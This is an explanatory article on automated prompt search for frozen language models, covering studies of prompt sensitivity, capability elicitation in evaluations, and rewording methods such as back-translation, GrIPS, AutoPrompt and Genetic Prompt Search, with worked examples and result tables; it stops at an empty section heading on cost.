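# Automated prompt search: finding better prompts for a language model without changing its weights

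## Why the wording of a prompt changes what an evaluation finds

Automated prompt search is a family of methods for improving a language model's performance by changing its prompt without changing its weights. A program produces many versions of an instruction, scores each on a small set of questions with known answers, and keeps the best. Developers use these methods to improve the performance of a model they already have. Evaluators, who measure what models can do, have a further reason to use them. A model may fail a test with one prompt and pass it with another, so evaluators who use a single hand-written prompt can underestimate the model's ability.

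A language model continues the text it receives, which is called the prompt. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. A frozen model is a trained model whose weights stay the same throughout the work.

### One task, two prompts

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a frozen model recognises covenants not to sue, which are contract clauses in which a party promises not to bring certain legal claims. The evaluator has 308 clauses, each labelled with the correct answer, yes or no. The prompt template is the fixed wording around each clause. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no solved examples, while a few-shot prompt also includes a few clauses with their answers. Accuracy is the share of clauses on which the model's answer matches the label. About half the labels are "yes", so a model that always answers yes scores about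 50%.

Before comparing prompts, the evaluator divides the clauses into a selection set and a held-out set. The evaluator uses the selection set (also called the validation, development or tuning set) to score prompts and choose among them, and the held-out set only for the reported result. The course text *Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that solved examples must not come from the held-out set, because they would pass information about the test into the prompt. It also advises fixing the permitted labels and the scoring rule before writing any prompt, and counting invalid answers.

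The task comes from LegalBench, a collection of legal tests, and has 308 clauses. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 154 of them. With the benchmark's standard few-shot prompt, it got 83 right, or 53.9%. With a zero-shot prompt containing only the rule, the clause and the question, it got 143 right, or 92.9%. The few-shot prompt had led the model to answer yes to 304 of the full 308 clauses. Two Claude models scored 96% to 97% with the same few-shot prompt, so an evaluator who used only that prompt would have ranked GPT-5.4 far below them and concluded that it could barely do the task.

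The paper comes from Aethis, a company whose own rule-checking system competes with the models. The zero-shot result is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest, cutting its system's lead from 67 clauses to 7. But the two prompts differ in more than wording, since only one contains solved examples. The company also retried only one of the five tasks on which GPT-5.4 showed the same habit.

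### Rewordings with the same meaning

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) isolated wording more strictly in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*. They gave thirteen models 100 short questions with a rule about answer length, changed only the sentence that stated the rule, and had a program count the words. Across the eleven models in the main analysis, answers had the right length 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" and 28.9% of the time with "Avoid using any number of words other than N". Negative phrasing is only part of the explanation, because in a comparison of nine models, a positive sentence that put the number at the end also lowered compliance, from 54.9% to 36.7%.

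Human annotators saw no such difference. All five agreed that "Your answer should have no length other than N words" requires exactly N words, yet the models complied 12.2 percentage points less often than with the plain version. The wording also changed how the models ranked. Claude Opus 4.8 came first under the plain wording and fifth under "Use no word count except N". No one style was always worse. When the rule concerned JSON, a strict data format, the "avoid" version gave the best results, 20.6% against 13.1% for the positive one. Evaluators therefore have to try several wordings, because no general rule identifies the good one in advance.

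These experiments test whether a model obeys an instruction, so the reworded sentence is the task itself. Rewording matters less when the model has to answer a question. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks, or standard test sets. The worst rewording lowered scores by an average of 0.38 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.66 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. For six models with publicly available weights, it lowered scores by 0 to 1.2 points. Typos, odd spacing and similar damage to words lowered every model's score more, by 6.5 to 9.4 points.

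Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, report a larger effect. Across 23 models, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 7.72 points on average, while rearranging sentences lowered it by 1.64. The synonym figure probably overstates the effect of rewording alone. In one of the paper's examples, the answer "Hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory in psychology, became "Ladder of necessities", which removes information a student would also need.

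Differences in results between prompts could be due to chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on two runs. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested this with four models, seven equivalent wordings of each question and five answers per wording. Answers differed in correctness more often between wordings than between repeated runs of the same wording, so chance does not explain the whole difference.

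The other is the scoring method, which explains a good deal. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried twelve templates on seven models. For Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates when the scorer compared the probabilities the model gave to each answer option. It fell to 0.005 when a second model read the full answer and judged it. But when human annotators checked a sample of answers, only 73% of questions received the same verdict under all twelve templates. On the rest, the template changed whether the answer was right, and the average stayed stable because the gains and losses largely cancelled.

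Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found the same pattern in four models. How well a particular template suited a particular question accounted for 54% of the per-question variability, and one template was rarely best for every question. This limits what a search can gain from a single template, because a wording that corrects the model's answers to some questions tends to make it get others wrong.

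### Whether sensitivity has shrunk

The effect of rewording alone seems to have shrunk on ordinary question answering, though unevenly. Sadrieh's review of earlier work includes a gap of up to 76 points between formats that differed only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and one of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for a Llama 2 model. Rewording lowers recent models' scores much less on standard multiple-choice tests, by at most 5.66 points on average in Romanou and colleagues' experiment and about 10 in Kostić and colleagues'. The comparison is loose, since the tests differ and rigid scoring may have widened some of the older gaps. Other changes that keep the meaning can still lower scores sharply. Romanou and colleagues found that stray characters around the prompt, such as quotation marks and line breaks, lowered Llama 3.1 8B's scores by an average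 of 21.6 points, and that some pairs of changes lowered the accuracy of another small model, Qwen3-8B, on MMLU by up to about 45%.

The most stable results come from *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), which tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. The prompts were a bare question, a detailed persona with a method to follow, and an instruction to reply with one letter only. GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8% across the prompts, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. However, scores this close to the maximum leave little room for improvement, and only a very bad prompt could lower them much.

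Wording can also make little difference when a model is very bad at a task. In the synonym experiment of Kostić and colleagues, the two weakest models lost less than one point on MMLU because they were already doing no better than random guessing. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) tested three models on calculations for electricity grids and found that the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was the most sensitive to the format of the prompt. The weakest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was badly wrong in at least 90% of cases whatever the format. Wording seems to matter most when a model can do a task but does not do it reliably.

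That would explain why studies disagree about whether better models are less sensitive to the prompt. *GraphInstruct* (2026), a benchmark in which models construct graphs, concludes that stronger models need less prompt engineering, but its figures only partly support this. The standard deviation of the score across four prompting strategies was 0.022 to 0.027 for the weakest models and 0.015 to 0.018 for the strongest, but 0.007 and 0.008 for two models in between.

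Letting a model reason step by step does not remove the problem. When Romanou and colleagues did this with Claude Opus 4.5, the loss from damaged wording fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), what models are sensitive to has partly changed: early models depended heavily on the phrasing and order of solved examples, while later ones depend more on the requested output format and the available tools.

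The better of two prompts on one model can also be the worse one on a newer model. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025), an elaborate set of rules scored 97% on 100 arithmetic problems with GPT-4o, while a simple step-by-step prompt scored 93%. With GPT-5 on the full benchmark, the rules scored 94.00% and the simple prompt scored 96.36%. The GPT-4o difference is only four problems, but the reversal is a reason to repeat a prompt search for each new model.

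### Capability elicitation and its two errors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines capability elicitation experiments as those that aim to bring out or strengthen a model's latent abilities after training, to learn as fully as possible what it can do. The main purpose is to avoid underestimating the model. If an evaluator tests for a dangerous ability with a poor prompt and finds nothing, a skilled user with a better prompt may still find it. After two years of such work, AISI acknowledges in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it may still generally underestimate the upper limit of models' capabilities.

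The opposite error is to overestimate a model by fitting the prompt to the test. If an evaluator reads the clauses a model got wrong and adds a sentence to the prompt for each, the instructions will work on those clauses but perhaps on no others. Trying many prompts on the same few clauses has a similar effect, even if nobody reads the clauses, because some prompt will do well by luck.

Simpson and colleagues disclose a case of this kind in their work. On three tasks, they refined the hints for their rule-checking system while looking at results on all the test questions, and only afterwards set half aside as held-out data. On six others, they refined the hints on one half and scored the other half once, so only these six tasks have true held-out results. Their zero-shot prompt for GPT-5.4 has a milder form of the weakness, because they tried it after seeing the model fail on the same clauses.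 A gain of 60 clauses out of 154 is far too large to come from picking the luckier of two prompts, but a gain of three or four could.

More searching reduces the first error and increases the second, unless the final score comes from data not used in the search. A good score on such data shows that the model can do the task with that prompt, but a bad score doesn't show whether another prompt would have worked.

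### Other ways to raise the score

Prompt search is one of several elicitation techniques. An evaluator can also add solved examples to the prompt or have the model reason longer before answering. Longer reasoning can matter much more than phrasing. On the law school test, three styles of prompt made no difference to the leading models, but Ku found that switching off the reasoning phase lowered scores by up to 8 points.

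A model can do more with tools such as a web browser or a Python interpreter, often used within a scaffold, a program that organises the model's work into steps. AISI found that the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a benchmark of software repairs by almost 40% in late 2024, though the advantage has since narrowed. An evaluator can also collect many attempts and pick the best, but *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* concludes that repeated attempts at one prompt understate what a model can achieve when the wording varies.

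All of these can leave the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning, by contrast, continues training on new examples and alters the weights, so the resulting score belongs to a changed model. Soft-prompt tuning is an intermediate case. A model converts each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and soft-prompt tuning uses training methods to adjust such numbers directly while the weights stay fixed. The result usually doesn't correspond to any readable sentence, and finding it requires access to the model's internals. Prompt search in ordinary words requires only sending text and reading the reply.

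### The comparison with training compute

AISI states, citing research, that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to make the model. The figure appears to come from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), a survey that gives the same two numbers.

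The survey measures an enhancement by its compute-equivalent gain, *C′*/*C*, where *C* is the compute used to train a model and *C′* is the estimated compute that a model without the enhancement would need to match the first model's performance with it. Often the survey could establish only a minimum. For example, Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20.

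| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold | over 10 on a coding benchmark | about 80 times |
| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 200 times |
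| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | unchanged |

Most of the enhancements exceeded 5 and some exceeded 20, so these numbers are thresholds rather than the ends of a range. Each gain applies to particular benchmarks, whereas more training compute would tend to improve performance generally. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, relied on results from 2023 and earlier, and had little confidence in any single estimate. Several entries in their table also involve fine-tuning, which isn't possible when the model's weights are frozen. The prompting techniques in the table are solved examples and step-by-step reasoning. It doesn't include automated search over wordings, so the figures of 5 and 20 are not estimates of what prompt search adds.

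## Starting prompts and mechanical ways to reword them

A prompt search starts from one or more seed prompts, usually written by people, and turns them into candidate prompts. The task model is the frozen model that answers the test questions, and the proposer is the system that writes the candidates. In the early searches, published between 2019 and 2022, the proposer was a translation system, a small language model or a program that moved phrases around, and it could do little more than reword. Later searches have large models compose whole instructions, but the older methods are easier to follow step by step and show what can go wrong when a machine rewrites a prompt.

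### Where seed prompts come from

Many starting prompts come from public collections. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes one with more than 2,000 prompts for about 170 datasets. Each prompt is a template with named slots for the parts of a test question, and its writer can list the permitted answers in a separate field. Under the collection's rules, contributors should use ordinary language and describe the task so that an adult without special training can understand it. In early experiments, prompts that left out the possible answers tended to do worse than prompts that listed them. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which used the collection to train a model called T0, reports 36 contributors and an average of 11.7 prompts per dataset.

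Bach and colleagues encouraged writers to produce 5 to 10 prompts or more for each dataset and to vary the wording. They wanted to train models that cope with different phrasings, but the advice also suits a search, because starting from several people's prompts makes the search less dependent on any one of them. Some of the collected prompts change the task, for example by giving the answer and asking for the question. The T0 project left such prompts out of its evaluation, and a search has to exclude them too.

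A poor seed can make a later gain look larger. *GrIPS* (Prasad, Hase and colleagues, 2022) ran the same search from two kinds of seed. The detailed seeds were instructions that a dataset's makers had written for people. The generic seeds told the model only to read the task carefully and choose from the listed answers. The table gives the average accuracy of early OpenAI models over eight tasks, before and after the search.

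| Task model | Detailed seed | Generic seed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48.38% to 53.68% (+5.30) | 51.87% to 54.29% (+2.42) |
| InstructGPT babbage | 55.37% to 57.79% (+2.42) | 52.37% to 54.41% (+2.04) |
| InstructGPT curie | 57.25% to 59.37% (+2.12) | 53.75% to 55.96% (+2.21) |

With GPT-2 XL, the detailed seed started with a lower score than the generic one, gained more than twice as much and still finished slightly lower. With curie, the generic seed started lower, and it also gained slightly more but finished lower. Babbage was an exception, because its weaker seed gained less. A gain is therefore hard to interpret without the seed's starting score. Part of it may come only from repairing faults that a careful writer would have avoided, while a seed already tuned by hand may leave nothing to gain, as happened in a 2026 pilot experiment.

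### Back-translation

One seed can serve as the example for all the rewording methods. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *GPS*, took it from the T0 prompts:

> {premise} Are we justified in saying that "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe?

The words in braces are slots. For each test question, a program fills the first with a passage and the second with a statement, and the task model classifies the statement as supported by the passage, contradicted by it or neither.

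Back-translation sends the prompt into another language and back again. Each step allows several acceptable translations, so the prompt often returns in different words. Xu and colleagues used eleven languages, among them Chinese, Arabic, German and Greek. One of the results was:

> {premise} Do we have reason to say this "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe?

The question is the same, though the English is a little worse.

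Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) introduced the use of back-translation on prompts in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, to better estimate what facts are stored in BERT, a Google model that predicts missing words. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) had introduced a test called LAMA, which turned facts into sentences with a gap and checked whether the model's most probable word was the right one. LAMA used a single handwritten prompt for each relation, such as "developed by" or "born in". Jiang and colleagues objected that a model may have learned a fact from sentences worded quite differently, so a score from one prompt is only a lower bound on what the model knows. Better prompts can raise that bound.

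Their example is DirectX, which is Microsoft software. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft second. Given "DirectX is created by", it ranked Microsoft first, but only narrowly. The reported log probabilities for the second prompt correspond to about 11% for Microsoft and 10% for Intel.

The experiment covered 41 relations with up to 1,000 test facts each. Jiang and colleagues produced candidates in two ways. They mined Wikipedia for sentences containing both halves of a known fact and kept the words that linked them, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" became "x was born in y". They also translated each seed into German in seven versions and each of those back into English in seven versions, which gave up to 49 rewordings. They ranked these by round-trip probability:

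*P*(German version | seed) × *P*(rewording | German version)

The first factor is the translation system's probability for the German version, and the second is its probability for the return translation. They kept at most 40 candidates per relation and scored them on about 950 facts per relation that did not overlap with the test.

The smaller BERT model reached 31.1% accuracy with the handwritten prompts and 34.1% with the best back-translated prompts. The larger one reached 32.3% with the handwritten prompts, 35.9% with back-translation, and 39.4% when the search could choose between mined and handwritten prompts. Combining many prompts, with a learned weight for each, raised accuracy to 39.6% for the smaller model and 43.9% for the larger one.

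Part of the improvement came from facts with common answers. For some relations most facts have the same answer, and always giving each relation's most common answer scores 22.0% overall. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy with every distinct answer counted equally. On that measure the smaller model scored 22.8% with both the handwritten prompts and the best back-translated ones, so its three-point gain in overall accuracy came from answers that occur often. The weighted combination still raised the score to 26.6%.

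Accuracy on individual relations changed far more than the averages did. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a prompt about sports positions raised accuracy by 23.2 points. For religion, the mined phrase "x who converted to y" beat the handwritten "x is affiliated with the y religion" by 60 points, which mainly suggests that the handwritten prompt was bad.

### Filling gaps and writing a second sentence

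A gap-filling method blanks out words and has a model supply new ones. T5 suits this because it was trained to restore missing stretches of text. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, used it to write templates from scratch. They gave T5 labelled examples with gaps around the answer word and looked for connecting words that fitted all the examples at once. For film reviews, T5 produced a template that adds "A ___ one." after the review, where the model fills in "great" or "terrible". Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with each template, so the weights changed.

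Xu and colleagues found that this recipe worked poorly with a frozen model. They instead blanked random words in handwritten prompts and let T5 fill them. Applied by hand to the example seed, the method gives:

> {premise} Are we ___ that "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe?

The proposer isn't given the words it replaces, so its replacements may not keep their meaning. For example, "certain", "right to think" and "wrong to think" fit the gap equally well, but "wrong to think" reverses the question.

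Jiang and colleagues tried having BERT itself replace one word of a prompt at a time, guided by facts with known answers. The share of test facts that at least one prompt recovered rose from 47.9% to 50.8%, but the accuracy of the best single prompt fell from 31.9% to 30.2%. They concluded that some of the new prompts had fitted the training facts too closely.

The continuation method shows the model the whole seed and asks for another sentence like it. Schick and Schütze (2021), in *Generating Datasets with Pretrained Language Models*, wrote the request that Xu and colleagues later adapted. It tells the model to write two sentences that mean the same thing, supplies the first and leaves the model to write the second. From the example seed, GPT-2 XL produced:

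> {premise} Are we justified in believing that "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe?

A larger version of T5 wrote a much stranger prompt, which opens with "If we were justified, would we think that it is the case that" and then repeats most of the seed. The search kept both prompts, and the stranger one scored higher. In Xu and colleagues' overall comparison, continuation with the larger T5 did best, back-translation came second, and gap filling hardly improved on the seeds.

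A model asked to reword a sentence may not preserve its meaning. Schick and Schütze checked a random sample of 100 sentence pairs by hand and found that only 47% of the pairs meant to have the same meaning did, or nearly did. GPT-2 XL turned "A man is playing the cello" into "The cello is playing the man", and "A plane is taking off" into "I want to be a pilot". The sample is small, the sentences were captions and headlines rather than prompts, and current models are far more capable. Still, the result shows that a weak proposer can feed a lot of unusable text into a search.

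### Editing phrases: GrIPS

Prasad and colleagues designed GrIPS for longer instructions and for models that outsiders can use only by sending text. A parser, a program that analyses grammar, first divides each sentence into phrases. GrIPS then applies four kinds of edit. The table shows a handwritten example of each, using the same seed.

| Edit | What the program does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | removes a phrase and stores it | {premise} Are we justified "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe? |
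| Swap | exchanges two phrases | {premise} Are we in saying that justified "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe? |
| Paraphrase | replaces a phrase with a small model's rewording of it | {premise} Are we right to claim that "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe? |
| Add | puts a deleted phrase back at a random phrase boundary | {premise} In saying that are we justified "{hypothesis}"? Yes, no, or maybe? |

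In each round, the search makes five candidates, each with one random edit to the current prompt, and scores them on a selection set of 100 examples. If the best candidate beats the current prompt, it becomes the starting point for the next round. Otherwise, the next round starts from the same prompt again. The search ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two rounds bring no improvement, so one run scores at most 50 candidates.

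The scoring rule is:

*score* = *balanced accuracy* + 10*H*, where *H* = −Σ *p*ᵧ log *p*ᵧ

Balanced accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 100, gives each label equal weight however often it occurs. Here *p*ᵧ is the share of examples that the model labels *y*, and the entropy, *H*, is largest when the model uses all labels equally often. With two labels and natural logarithms, an even split adds 6.9 points to the score and a split of 90 to 10 adds 3.3. A prompt with 58% balanced accuracy and an even split would therefore score 64.9, higher than the 63.3 for a prompt with 60% balanced accuracy and a split of 90 to 10. The entropy bonus steers the search away from prompts that lead the model to give most examples the same label. When Prasad and colleagues removed it, GPT-2 XL's final accuracy fell by 1.48 points.

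They tested GrIPS on eight tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative, using 300 held-out examples for each. Average accuracy rose by 9.36 points to 58.90% for GPT-2 XL, by 4.29 points to 60.09% for babbage, and by 2.36 points to 66.07% for curie. Always giving the most common label would have scored 59.83%. GPT-2 XL was still below that baseline despite making the largest gain, and only curie was clearly above it.

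GrIPS also beat human rewriting, by 1.5 points for curie and by more for the other models. Three of the researchers had spent nearly five hours revising the instructions according to published guidelines. GrIPS had the advantage of 100 labelled examples per task. With only 20 examples, its gain for babbage fell from 4.27 points to 1.0.

Deletion was the most useful edit. Removing it from the search lowered GPT-2 XL's accuracy by 2.56 points, while removing any one of the other edits lowered it by 1.0 to 1.3. Keeping the five best prompts after each round, instead of one, raised the same model's score from 53.68% to 56.50% but took about five times as much computation. Tasks on which the first-round candidates' scores varied widely tended to gain most from the search. The correlation was 0.94 for GPT-2 XL, 0.75 for babbage and 0.51 for curie, though the curie result could be chance with only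 eight tasks.

Some of the best-performing prompts make no sense. For the tweets, GPT-2 XL's best instruction was "In this task, you are given a text from tweets . There." It raised accuracy even though it names neither the task nor the two possible answers. This was probably possible because Prasad and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two permitted labels and took the higher, so the prompt didn't need to state the options. A model that has to write its own answer would be unlikely to answer correctly with such a prompt.

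In *Plum*, Pan, Xing and colleagues (2024) later separated the edits from the search method. They define a prompt's neighbours as all prompts within one edit of it, so any general search method can move from neighbour to neighbour. They tried six methods, including genetic search. Back-translation and the other rewording methods can also supply candidates to almost any search.

### AutoPrompt and unreadable prompts

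Two years before GrIPS, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, gave up readable wording altogether. Their prompts contain a few "trigger" positions that any word or fragment of a word can fill. To choose a word, the program uses the gradient, which describes how small changes in the model's input would change the probability of the correct answer. For each word in the vocabulary, represented by a list of numbers **w**, the program calculates:

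**w** · ∇ log *P*(correct answer | prompt)

AutoPrompt estimates how much each word would help in a given position. It runs the model with each of the words that have the highest estimates, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Like soft-prompt tuning, AutoPrompt leaves the weights fixed but requires access to the model's internals, so it can't work on a model that an evaluator reaches only through a company's text interface.

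On film reviews, RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, scored 91.4% with its best trigger, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", and 85.2% with a handwritten prompt. On the LAMA facts, AutoPrompt reached 43.3% with the smaller BERT model, compared with 34.1% for Jiang and colleagues' best single prompts.

Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier tests had shown. However, their search used up to 1,000 facts per relation, so it may instead have built hints about likely answers into the prompt. To prevent this, they excluded names and any answer from the training facts from the trigger words. This stops the search from putting those answers directly into the prompt, but they also report that with unbalanced data the prompts often just made the most common label more likely. Their method, AutoPrompt, also didn't beat handwritten prompts on every relation.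 For "is the capital of", the handwritten prompt scored 73.9% and AutoPrompt scored 40.2%.

Unreadable prompts are also harder to evaluate, because the only evidence that they work is their score. A person can see that "x who converted to y" is about religion and guess where it will fail, but can't do this with a string of fragments.

### Checks on each rewording

A program can make several checks before it calls the task model. The most basic is whether every input slot is still there. A translation system may translate the word "premise" inside the braces, and a deletion may remove the slot, so that the passage never reaches the model. Xu and colleagues discarded candidates without valid slots. The position of a slot can matter too. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) reused Jiang and colleagues' prompts with models that write from left to right, and had to drop those that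 didn't end with the gap for the answer.

The program should also remove duplicates, because back-translation can return the seed unchanged or produce the same sentence through two different languages. Duplicates waste model calls on scoring the same prompt twice and make the set of candidates look more varied than it is.

The answer options have to stay the same when a prompt is reworded. If "maybe" comes back from translation as "perhaps", a scorer that accepts only "maybe" will mark correct answers wrong. Swapping the options is worse. When Gao and colleagues swapped "great" and "terrible" as the words for positive and negative reviews, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 83.2%, even though they fine-tuned the model, which gave it a chance to learn the reversal that a frozen model doesn't have. Storing the options in a separate field, as PromptSource does, lets a search reword the question without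 changing them.

It is harder to check whether a reworded prompt keeps its meaning. Round-trip probability is a rough guide, since a translation system tends to give low probability to a bad translation, but it can't replace a reader. If the meaning changes, the score is still valid because the labels still decide which answers are right, but a higher score can't show that the model understood the instruction. In another of the GrIPS tasks, the search replaced part of a grammar instruction so that GPT-2 XL was told to answer "no" when a question was correct, the opposite of the original, and accuracy went up.

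### Staying close to the seed or moving away

These checks favour rewordings close to the seed, but a search also needs candidates that behave differently, because choosing among prompts that all get the same questions right achieves nothing. Jiang and colleagues measured how far apart their prompts were by counting the edits needed to turn one into another. Mined prompts differed by 3.27 edits on average and back-translated ones by 2.73. The further apart two prompts were, the more the facts the model got right tended to differ between them, although the correlation was weak, at 0.25.

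In their results with the smaller BERT model, the best single prompt came from back-translating the handwritten one, which kept most candidates sensible. But for 52.6% of the facts, at least one prompt in the mined and handwritten set recovered the answer, compared with 47.9% for the back-translated set. The wider set could therefore recover more facts, but it needed a better way of choosing and combining prompts. The 52.6% also includes lucky guesses, since a model that gets dozens of attempts at a fact will sometimes be right by accident.

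Xu and colleagues attributed the limits of simple rewording to a lack of variety. In one of their tasks, the model continues a description, and the seed prompt is "Then how does it continue?" Back-translation changed "does" to "will". The larger T5 produced a question about what was most likely to happen next, which is closer to what the task tests. That rewording adds information to the seed, so a strict check on meaning might have rejected it. GrIPS can't make such an improvement because, apart from paraphrasing, it only removes and rearranges what the instruction already contains.

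Small changes can still be worth trying on their own. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) changed prompts in one linguistic respect at a time, such as the forms of words, and found significant gains in many models. The gains remained after controlling for the prompt's length, the variety of its vocabulary and its similarity to training data. Close rewordings are also easy to produce and check, so they are a sensible first step. Rewording the best results again lets a search move further from the starting prompt, but each round can add a mistake to those already made.

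## A genetic search over handcrafted prompts, step by step

Genetic Prompt Search (GPS) rewords a set of handwritten prompts, scores the results, and rewords the best ones, repeating this for several rounds. Xu and colleagues borrowed the idea from genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, makes slightly changed versions of the fittest, and scores the new versions. In GPS, the candidates are prompts and fitness is accuracy on a few labelled examples.

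### The algorithm

GPS starts with a set of seed prompts, a selection set of 32 labelled examples and a proposer. The user also fixes the number of rounds and a number *K*, which is how many prompts survive each round. The program then takes these steps:

1. Score every prompt in the current generation by its accuracy on the selection set.
2. Keep the *K* prompts with the highest scores and store them.
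3. Have the proposer reword these survivors. Discard any rewording that repeats an existing prompt or has lost an input slot. The rest form the next generation.
4. Go back to step 1. The main experiment ran for six rounds.
5. Pool the survivors of every round, score them again on the same 32 examples and return the best *K*.

Xu and colleagues set *K* to the number of seeds, so the first cut keeps every seed for the proposer to reword. They worried that with a small *K* the search might drop the bad handwritten prompts and simply return the good ones. In their cost estimate, *K* is 5 and each generation has 30 prompts, or about six rewordings per survivor. To get different rewordings of the same prompt, they had the language model draw each word at random from the most likely words, those that together hold 90% of the probability.

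Step 5 protects the search against bad rounds. If all the rewordings of a prompt are worse than the original, the search can still select an early prompt from the pool, even an unchanged seed. For example, GPS kept the handwritten prompt on a task about continuing a description when GPT-2 XL was the proposer.

The second scoring probably adds no evidence, however. T0, the task model in the main experiment, normally picks the permitted answer to which it gives the highest probability. This involves no randomness, so a prompt that scored well by luck on the 32 examples gets the same score again. A later genetic search, described in *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025), deletes words from prompts containing solved examples. It instead re-ranks its prompts on a whole labelled set at the end, to reduce overfitting to the imperfect score that guided the search.

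### Two rounds worked by hand

Suppose there are three seeds, A, B and C, so *K* is 3, and the proposer rewords each survivor twice. The scores below are invented and give the number of correct answers out of 32.

| Generation | Scores | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | A 22, B 19, C 17 | A, B, C |
| First rewording | A1 24, A2 21, B1 20, B2 25, C1 16, C2 19 | B2, A1, A2 |
| Second rewording | B2a 23, B2b 26, A1a 24, A1b 20, A2a 22, A2b 18 | B2b, A1a, B2a |

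All three seeds pass the first selection. After the first rewording, the best prompt comes from B, although A was the better seed. A search that followed only the best seed would have missed that prompt. Both rewordings of C fail, so C's line ends there.

The final pool contains nine prompts. B2b is first with 26, and B2, which is a round older, is second with 25. A1 and A1a tie for third with 24, and the published algorithm has no rule for ties. Ties are common because there are so few examples that each answer is worth 3.1 percentage points.

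The three returned prompts averaged 78.1% accuracy on the selection set, compared with 60.4% for the three seeds. But seed A alone scored 68.8%, so picking the best seed without rewriting anything would have given almost half of that gain. The winning scores are also likely to be too high, because the search chose these prompts for their high scores on this set.

### Results on ten tasks

T0 has 11 billion parameters. Its developers kept four types of task out of its training to use as tests. Xu and colleagues used ten of these test tasks. ANLI (counted as three tasks), CB and RTE involve judging whether one text follows from another. WSC and Winogrande involve identifying what a pronoun or a gap refers to, COPA and HellaSwag involve choosing the most plausible cause, effect or continuation, and WiC involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The seeds were the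 PromptSource prompts for each task.

A prompt search may improve T0 less than it would other models of its time, because training on varied prompts seems to have made T0 less sensitive to wording. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, raising the number of training prompts per dataset from 1 to an average of 5.7 narrowed the spread of scores across test prompts on 7 of 11 datasets.

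Xu and colleagues ran the search three times, with a different sample of 32 labelled examples each time. They measured accuracy on the tasks' evaluation questions and averaged it over all *K* final prompts, so the result doesn't depend on one prompt. Every method that learned from examples was given 32. Methods that train numerical parameters used 16 of these for training and 16 to check the result.

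| Method | What it changes | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over three samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | nothing | 57.52% | – |
| Solved examples in the prompt | text of the prompt | 51.28% | 1.66 |
| Black-box tuning | soft prompt, without gradients | 57.82% | 0.03 |
| Prompt tuning | soft prompt, with gradients | 58.56% | 0.20 |
| GrIPS | wording | 58.66% | 0.35 |
| GPS | wording | 60.12% | 1.40 |
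| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 61.73% | 0.09 |

GPS gained 2.60 points over the handwritten prompts, the most of any method that doesn't change the weights, but it was less stable than GrIPS. With only three samples and a standard deviation of 1.40, the usual 95% interval for its average gain runs from about −0.9 to 6.1 points. Its lead of 1.46 points over GrIPS is about as large as the standard deviation, so GrIPS could easily come out ahead with other examples.

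The poor result for solved examples is probably due more to T0 than to the use of solved examples. Xu and colleagues put only two in each prompt, and they suspect that such prompts differed too much from those T0 was trained on.

Most of full fine-tuning's lead over GPS comes from one task, HellaSwag, where it scored 49.75% against 38.85% for GPS. Its average lead on the other nine tasks is about 0.6 points, and on one of them, RTE, GPS scored almost 5 points higher. With 32 examples, a better prompt can perform almost as well as retraining the whole model, though Xu and colleagues expect training to do better with hundreds or thousands of examples.

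### What the search costs

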